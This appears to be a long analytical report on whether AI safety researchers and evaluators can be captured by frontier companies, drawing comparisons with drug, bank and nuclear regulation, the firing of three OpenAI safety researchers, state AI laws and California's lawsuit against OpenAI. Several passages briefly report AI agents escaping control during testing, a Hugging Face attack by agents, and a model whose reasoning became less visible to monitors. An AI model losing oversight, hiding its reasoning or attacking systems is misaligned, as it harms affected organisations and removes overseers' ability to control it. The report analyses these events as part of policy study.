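Waiting periods for people who come from companies have a different drawback. Benton could work on Google DeepMind and Engels on Anthropic in the meantime, but METR would lose each man's help with the company he knows best. Frontier companies change their models and methods so quickly that much of what the two men know could be out of date a year later.

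Recusal would be more effective and less burdensome. American officials who begin looking for a job with a company must generally step back from government work that affects it. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule and apply it from the first conversation about a job. A team as small as METR's would then need a replacement ready, perhaps from another organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* already suggests that auditors form consortia when one group lacks the expertise.

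Medicine offers a compromise that keeps former insiders' knowledge available. Bak-Coleman describes the rules two American heart associations set for panels that write treatment guidelines. A member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a former Anthropic researcher could tell METR's team where to look and how to interpret what it finds, while colleagues without such ties draw the conclusions.

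AI evaluators feel a stronger pull from the companies they assess than bank supervisors do, because they have fewer employers to choose from and because the companies control the models and computing power their research needs. The banking evidence suggests that this pull need not make them lenient. But bank supervisors can make themselves valuable by enforcing many binding rules. AI evaluators have far fewer to enforce, so they can be less sure that strictness will help their careers. They are also at a disadvantage compared with drug reviewers, who can see the important evidence without changing employers.

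## Does a commitment to reducing risk protect researchers from capture?

Many AI safety researchers say they entered the field to prevent a catastrophe, and some people think this makes them hard to capture. Anyone who believes that AI could kill everyone has little reason to keep quiet about a dangerous model for a bonus or a better job title. Money and status should therefore influence AI safety researchers less than they influenced doctors or economists, and capture should be weaker.

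The argument that a commitment to reducing risk protects AI safety researchers from the kind of capture seen in pharmaceuticals, finance and energy assumes that the researchers really have that commitment, that it makes them harder to influence, and that experts in those industries lacked anything like it.

### Evidence that researchers mean it

The field's history supports the claim about motive. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces its roots to writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Early researchers can't have joined for the money, because there was hardly any. Recent recruits' motives are harder to judge, since they can now follow their conscience while earning far more than a professor.

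Better evidence comes from people who gave something up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million of his shares by refusing to sign its agreement not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He couldn't have known that OpenAI would soon drop the agreement.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. The Irish Times, reprinting a New York Times article, quotes an Anthropic employee who told colleagues that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Staff at OpenAI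 and Google DeepMind posted similar fears.

These people were willing to alarm the public. But a general warning about AI is easier for an employer to tolerate than a finding that its next model isn't fit for release.

The same is true of "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of 28 July 2026 in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 867 signers gave their names and 267 did not. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier company staff, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three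 Safety Researchers*.

The letter is good evidence that fear of AI is common inside the companies, but weak evidence that staff will defy their employers, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it too. The signers wanted the means to slow down if necessary and didn't ask their companies to stop anything. Even so, nearly a quarter of them withheld their names. Some may have feared for their jobs, though others may just have wanted to avoid journalists.

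After Coxon resigned, staff urged executives to pause development, and Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation and to back bills in Illinois and California. OpenAI itself attributes its positions to how fast its technology is advancing.

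Researchers' independence may not come entirely from their commitment to reducing risk, since the most sought-after researchers also have bargaining power because they are scarce. Companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The older experts were sincere too

Most doctors also want to help people, and many are sure that drug companies don't affect their judgement. In *Of Principles and Pens*, Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001) asked trainee doctors about the companies' promotions. Of those who replied, 61% said promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed other doctors were equally unaffected.

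*Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) compared payment records with the prescriptions of nearly 280,000 American doctors. Doctors who had accepted even one meal from the maker of a drug prescribed that drug more often, relative to its alternatives, than doctors who had accepted none. The average meal cost less than $20. Doctors who already liked a drug may have been more willing to attend a meal about it, so this doesn't prove that the meals changed anyone's prescribing. But few of the doctors who accepted meals can have thought they were putting a meal ahead of their patients' welfare.

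Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006, had long trusted banks' self-interest to keep them from taking ruinous risks, so banks did not need to pay him to hold that view. In October 2008, he told Congress that he was in a state of "shocked disbelief".

Nuclear power offers a closer parallel. Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, believed reactors could supply humanity with almost unlimited energy, and also pressed hard for them to be safer. In his memoir, *The First Nuclear Era* (1994), he recalls a powerful congressman telling him that if he was so worried about safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post in 1973.

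The older experts were sincere too, but AI safety researchers differ from them somewhat in what they believe. Greenspan trusted the banks, doctors generally expect approved drugs to work, and Weinberg thought nuclear power was worth its risks. These beliefs mostly suited their industries. Many AI safety researchers start out believing that AI could be disastrous, which suits AI companies much less well.

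But few of these researchers want to abandon AI. "Pacing the Frontier" opens with the claim that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Someone who believes this and also fears catastrophe can easily conclude that the right people should build AI carefully, and the frontier companies describe themselves as those people.

### Executives who warn about their own product

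Leaders of AI companies also differ from tobacco and oil executives in what they say publicly about risk. In *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954), American tobacco companies said they believed their products did not injure health. Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, told an oil congress in Beijing in 1997 that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", and Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to improve their models more slowly.

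*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) accepts that this limits the comparison with tobacco but offers a cynical explanation. By stressing the danger and how hard it is to deal with, executives may present themselves as the only people who can handle it. If regulators then rely on the companies for guidance, the industry gains control over its own oversight.

AI-related shares fell worldwide on the Monday after Amodei and other leaders called for a slowdown, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Investors should have welcomed the warnings if they were only a way to win influence or advertise a powerful product. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet publicly traded, so other companies' shareholders bore the immediate loss, but both were planning to sell shares and had reason to care how investors reacted.

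Anthropic's filing for that sale also warns of "existential" risks, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information*. The warning deserves less weight because American law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, and doing so makes a company harder to sue later.

Executives who admit that AI could be catastrophic can't easily pay researchers to deny it, as tobacco companies did with the harms of smoking. They can still play down the risk from a particular model, and their general warnings may make them more believable when they do.

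### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its policy on dangerous capabilities, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that promise. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

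The case for this change rests on an old argument for founding a safety-minded AI company at all:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does.
2. The world is safer if careful developers are at the frontier than if only careless ones are.
3. A company that stops while its rivals continue will lose its place, along with its influence over rules and research.
4. A careful company that stops alone may therefore make the world less safe.

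A sincere person can believe every step, and all of them may be true. The Irish Times mentions competitive Chinese models and the companies' fear that agreeing among themselves to slow down would break antitrust law. Amodei can want everyone to slow down and refuse to do so alone without being hypocritical, just as a government can favour disarmament treaties and keep its weapons until others sign.

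But a company that cared only about profit would want the same conclusion. Under the new policy, Anthropic might pause only when it is well ahead, which may never happen in a close race. The old pledge was valuable because it named in advance a condition under which the company would stop, even if stopping was expensive. Without such a condition, it is difficult for outsiders, and perhaps for staff, to tell whether a decision to continue is principled or just convenient.

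Individual researchers can reason in the same way. Suppose that an employee thinks an upcoming release is dangerous. An objection has a 5% chance of stopping it and a 30% chance of costing the employee their job. An employee who still has the job next year will have a 20% chance of preventing an equally bad decision then. The expected number of bad decisions prevented is

0.05 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.19

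for someone who objects, and 0.20 for someone who keeps quiet. These numbers are invented, but the employee in the example cares about nothing except preventing harm and still comes out slightly in favour of silence. Next year, the same calculation could give the same answer.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers, whom the press identified as Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. All three had been pressing for more outside scrutiny or slower development.

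The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times. In September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak and suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. OpenAI dismissed them a week later.

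OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers because they had more than once broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denies punishing them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company added that its investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the three had described, but it did not say what the breach was.

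All three dispute this. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and says managers objected to how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it.

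OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies being the source of the leak.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. In OpenAI's favour, it had let all three voice their fears publicly for weeks. On 11 September, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Any company may also dismiss people who leak its secrets. But OpenAI has not publicly identified any secret that the three leaked. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman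 on 29 October asking what they had shared and why it justified dismissal, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

The dismissals could deter other staff even if OpenAI had good reasons for them, because people who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell what is safe to do themselves. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be understandable. OpenAI says it is still committed to bringing in outside assessors.

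The Democrats' letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The employees' concern led them to speak up but didn't change the decision.

Dismissals and resignations can also make a company's staff less worried about risk overall, even if nobody changes their mind. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a leading member of OpenAI's safety team, had quit shortly before and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism". If the most worried people keep leaving, those who remain will be less worried on average, much as industrial selection can bias a field even when its researchers are honest.

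### Cultural capture

Some forms of influence may work even better on sincere people. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, James Kwak (2014) tried to explain how financial regulators could come to share the banks' outlook without bribes or job offers. He called this cultural capture and argued that people tend to adopt the views of those they identify with, regard as having higher status, or know socially. He expected this to matter most when a problem is so complex that its merits don't point to a clear answer.

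All three conditions exist in AI safety. Researchers who test models and researchers who build them often have the same training and read the same forums, and people who have built a frontier model have great prestige. Many researchers also know one another. The Irish Times describes encrypted chats and private dinners among staff from several companies.

A shared fear of catastrophe may make researchers more susceptible to capture. A safety researcher will probably be wary when a salesman says a model is safe, but less wary when a friend who also worries about extinction says the same. Publishing a damaging report about that friend's team can feel like attacking an ally.

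But social ties can spread alarm as easily as reassurance, and Coxon's warning spread quickly through the same sort of chats. Cultural capture is also hard to distinguish from agreement for good reasons, since people close to a company may share its view because they know more. A fair test would be to give the same evidence to equally expert reviewers with and without friends at the company, and compare their conclusions.

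### When disclosure makes advice worse

Conscientious people with a conflict of interest usually want to declare it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that declaring it can backfire. They asked students to estimate the value of coins in several jars, which the students saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine the jars closely before suggesting a figure.

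Some advisers earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate, and on average they suggested about $16. Others earned more if the guess was too high. They suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew trusted the advice less, but didn't lower their guesses enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate more, either because they expect the listener to discount the advice or because they feel that a fair warning has earned them some licence. The second reason could affect even honest AI evaluators, who might relax their guard after declaring a grant or a job offer. But advising someone about coins in a jar is very different from writing a safety report that carries the evaluator's name and that other experts will read. Disclosure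 can also have a better effect. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who had to disclose their conflicts often avoided them when they could.

### Does the shared worldview exaggerate catastrophe?

Critics of AI safety research also worry about bias in the opposite direction. Bo and colleagues summarise complaints that the field's ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and related movements have made it ideologically uniform and excluded other perspectives. According to these critics, researchers overestimate the chance of catastrophe and neglect harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination or emotional dependence on chatbots.

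Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, mostly academics recruited through one conference. Those with technical backgrounds tended to place less value on studies of people and to work less often with other disciplines. A field with these tendencies could easily miss harms that don't show up in tests of a model.

Some evidence suggests that specialists give higher estimates of catastrophic risk than other careful forecasters. In a 2022 tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Hubinger's figure is more than three times the experts' and covers only a decade. People who think the danger is great are more likely to choose a career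 in AI safety, so the field's average estimate would be high even if its members didn't influence each other.

People who share the worldview reply that the sceptics' record is worse. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. Those who share the worldview also argue that even a 1% chance of extinction would justify far more work on the risk than is being done, and that the Hugging Face attack made one of their supposedly speculative fears real. These are good replies to the claim that their fears are baseless, but forecasters who underestimated AI's mathematical ability may still be right about extinction.

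*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people on whether attention to existential risk leads to neglect of other harms. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. That is reassuring about public opinion, but it is weak evidence about research budgets, because a grant for one project can't also pay for another.

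This kind of bias is capture only if it serves the industry. It could do so if attention to future disasters spared companies awkward questions about products they already sell. But it could also harm those companies, because the same fears have led to calls to slow their work.

### What whistleblower law adds

Employees who act on their convictions may need legal protection. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary American whistleblower law mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, and that many of the risks that worry AI researchers aren't illegal. The older industries have stronger rules. Nuclear workers are specifically protected when they raise safety concerns, and people who report securities fraud can receive 10–30% of the money the government collects in large cases.

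California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. But late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The main protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer who happens to notice a problem may have no claim. It covers reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not conversations with an outside group such as Redwood.

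A bill in the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The bill was still pending on 5 November, nearly 18 months after its introduction, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

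This kind of protection could change the calculation for the employee in the earlier example. If it cut the chance of dismissal from 30% to 10%, an objection would prevent 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.23 bad decisions on average, more than staying silent would. The law would help less when an employer gives another reason for a dismissal and the two sides disagree about the facts, as at OpenAI.

AI safety researchers' fear of catastrophe gives them some protection against capture that experts in the older industries mostly lacked. The contrast is greatest with oil, whose executives denied the dangers of their product, while AI executives speak openly about theirs. It is smaller with drugs and finance, because doctors and economists were often just as sincere and still came to favour the industry. Nuclear power is the closest match, since many of its experts also believed in a technology whose accidents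 they feared. Weinberg's career shows that such experts can warn honestly about the dangers and still have no power over what happens next.

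## What changes when no regulator licenses frontier AI?

A researcher who thinks a new model is too dangerous to release can object, resign or go to the press, but can't stop the release. American officials can't stop it by withholding approval either, because no law requires approval. Drug and nuclear regulators can withhold approval, which lets them demand evidence from companies but also gives companies a reason to win them over.

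### How a drug gets its licence

Before a company tests a new drug on people, it must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the first trial. It can usually begin if the agency doesn't object within 30 days, though the FDA can halt a trial that turns out to be dangerous. The company typically starts with a few dozen volunteers to check safety, moves on to a few hundred patients to find a suitable dose, and then runs larger trials to learn whether the drug works. Since 1962, American law has let a new drug onto the market only if well-controlled studies show that it works, so a company that skips the trials can't sell the drug.

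A drug application to the FDA contains full reports of the trials, including the failures, and data on individual patients. The agency's statisticians can redo the analysis, and its inspectors can visit the hospitals and factories. If the evidence falls short, the FDA refuses approval and lists what is missing. If it approves the drug, it also decides what the label may claim and can order further studies.

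The thalidomide disaster, which Birhane and colleagues call a watershed for drug regulation, shows why a regulator's power to refuse matters. In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, already a popular sedative in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, while the company pressed her and her superiors to hurry. She didn't know that the drug caused birth defects, but she didn't have to prove it was harmful, because the company had to show it was safe. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to birth defects in thousands of babies.

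### How licensing regulators became targets

Drug companies press individual reviewers, and since 1992 they have also paid fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers. These fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the agency's work on human drugs. Every five years the agency and the industry negotiate the fees and the deadlines for reviewing applications. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. The fees also sped up reviews that had kept patients waiting for good drugs, and a company pays whether or not the FDA approves its product.

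In 2021, the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of the 11 outside experts it consulted had endorsed the main evidence. Congressional investigators later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen, even preparing a joint briefing for those experts. But the FDA's statisticians had objected in writing, so critics could use the agency's records to challenge its decision.

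Nuclear regulators have had similar trouble. Until 1975, one American agency both promoted nuclear power and licensed the plants. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gets most of its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates. In 2001, its staff suspected cracks in a reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner persuaded them to wait until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

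A licence also protects the public only as well as the rules behind it. In November 2026, California joined other states in opposing proposals by the same commission, saying they would weaken oversight of reactors without good reason (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Confronts Trump Administration’s Continued Attempts to Prioritize Industry*, 2026).

Bank supervisors license banks and then keep examining them, with the right to see their loan files. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and a bank that disliked it could move to another supervisor by changing its charter. Washington Mutual, which supplied more than a tenth of the office's revenue, collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the office two years later.

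### Who has to prove what

Frontier AI companies have no licensing officials to win over, so one route to regulatory capture is missing. But researchers who suspect a company of hiding tests also lack the kind of official file that Turner and colleagues could check for antidepressants.

A licence also changes what happens when the evidence is missing. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous. They would approve it if the chance were below 5%, and courts would let them ban it if the chance were above 50%. The company has an unpublished test that would move the officials' estimate to either 2% or 70%.

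- If the model needs a licence, it stays off the market at 20%. The company has to reveal the test to have any hope of selling the model.
- If officials have to prove danger, the model stays on sale at 20%. A good result would gain the company nothing with officials, and a bad one would end its sales, so it does best to keep quiet.

The officials are equally uncertain in both cases, but only the licence makes their uncertainty expensive for the company.

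Demanding more evidence before regulating can favour the companies that hold the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments should start with rules that bring evidence to light, such as requirements to register models and report incidents. A legislature can justify requiring companies to disclose what they know about a model without first proving that the model is dangerous.

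The demand for evidence can still be sincere. A rule based on a mistaken fear could deny people a useful product. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who know little about AI turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have their own interests, so legislating in haste can lead to capture too. But this objection applies much more strongly to detailed technical rules than to a duty to disclose test results.

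### What 17 interviews found

Without a licence to win, companies have more reason to influence whether governments write rules at all and which risks the rules cover. To study this influence in the United States, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, research and civil society, and a few were in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

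| Form of influence | What it means | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, briefings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing the researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Trading on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
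| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger Stigler emphasised. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

The interviews also suggest how a company can set the agenda without lying. It can publish a safety policy that gives lawmakers a model for the law. It can keep the discussion on technical details, where it knows more than anyone else. One former congressional staffer compared debating a company on those details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A company can also draw attention to some uses of AI and away from others, such as policing and surveillance.

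These counts show what experts noticed, not how much any tactic changed policy. The list the interviewers supplied may also have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, and at the time no one in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules specifically for general-purpose AI. The study is therefore better evidence about how companies try to influence policy than about whether they succeed. But academic capture ranked high, which suggests that influence over researchers can reach officials even without a licensing agency.

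### What 100 news articles found

Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news coverage. They used earlier research, reports by campaign groups and their own discussions to list 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then checked for these mechanisms in 100 articles, 25 that they had collected themselves and 75 sampled from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act.

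Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and entirely different ones for 35. After discussing their differences, they agreed on 249 instances in total. Influence over public debate and evasion of the law were the most common categories. Nearly half of the articles also contained an argument that the team regarded as a justification for capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

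The results depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles it collected itself but only 3% of the Reuters sample. Jobs that created a conflict between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Journalists can also report a public quarrel more easily than a private meeting, so these percentages don't measure how common the practices are.

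A larger problem is that someone who tells a reporter that a rule would stifle innovation may be correct, or at least sincere. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the argument counts as capture only if it was part of an industry effort that moved policy away from the public interest. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much capture occurred or what caused it. Their list of 249 instances gives investigators useful leads, but it does not establish that each one was capture.

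Wei and colleagues report that Cédric O, a former French minister, lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped Mistral, a French AI company he had co-founded. Companies also tried to raise the amount of computing power at which a model would count as advanced, so that the rules would cover fewer models. Both efforts were aimed at the law itself, so neither required influencing a decision about a particular model.

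### The law in December 2026

The EU doesn't license AI models, but it has gone furthest towards forcing companies to provide evidence about them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, so it is up to officials to start an investigation.

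The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

Several states have gone further. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys American laws and bills as of October 2026. Many of these would have the government approve the organisations that check AI rather than the models themselves. The table also lists two state laws that apply directly to frontier developers.

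| Measure | Status | Duty on AI companies | Who needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | None | Evaluators that want official status |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers need a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Nobody, but auditors must be competent and financially independent |
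| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans; report incidents | Nobody |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | None; companies may volunteer | Up to five evaluators in a pilot |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | The largest frontier developers need an assessment every six months | Evaluators |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier models need an audit twice a year | Evaluators |

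The federal draft would also override some state AI laws. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to approve evaluators, and an Ohio bill would offer them a voluntary licence. A separate California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029.

Licensing an evaluator has very different effects from licensing a model. Under California's SB 813, the state can decide that an evaluator is competent and independent, but no company has to hire one. Illinois will make audits compulsory for large frontier developers, so they will have to produce some evidence, but they still won't need a regulator's approval before selling a model.

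Licensing evaluators also gives companies a reason to prefer evaluators who are likely to pass them. In Connecticut, for example, a company that passes an assessment can use it as supporting evidence in civil cases. Something similar happened in finance. From 1975, American regulators officially recognised certain credit-rating agencies, and financial rules relied on their ratings. This recognition made the ratings more valuable but did not make them more accurate. The sellers of mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies, which gave top ratings to many investments that collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

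How a law defines risk matters as much as who checks for it. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. This high threshold would stop officials from blocking ordinary products over minor faults, but it would exclude most of the harms that AI already causes, and probably the attack on Hugging Face.

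Kalkar and colleagues want independent evaluation to cover everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks at frontier companies. They work for organisations in the evaluation field that could gain business from this, though that doesn't make them wrong. They also cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed. The lack of such a requirement in federal law is consistent with capture, but Congress fails to pass many popular measures for other reasons.

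### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A court can examine a product after something goes wrong, even if nobody had to approve it in advance. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models without proper oversight when it knew they were dangerous. Its two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, come from general laws that weren't written for AI.

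California had already been trying to get evidence from OpenAI for months. It announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Fifteen states had also demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

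During California's investigation, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed attacks. But California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its inquiries.

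OpenAI disputes this account. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI developer had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the state. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed them.

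A drug company that answered the FDA in the way California describes would simply not get its approval. OpenAI can keep selling its existing models while it argues with the state about what it must hand over. The fines may not put much pressure on it either. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be

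80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled, and reach a far larger sum. California also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it works, and these orders could matter much more.

Lawsuits have some advantages over licences. A judge can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its executives testify under oath. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had hidden trials in which its antidepressant Paxil failed to help children. The FDA's approval process had not made those results public. The company denied wrongdoing but settled within three months and agreed to publish summaries of its trials.

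Courts may also be harder to capture than an agency that deals with the same few companies every day, because there are many possible plaintiffs and a company can't easily win them all over. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users. *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, from the Russian trade site Sostav, reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to pause AI development.

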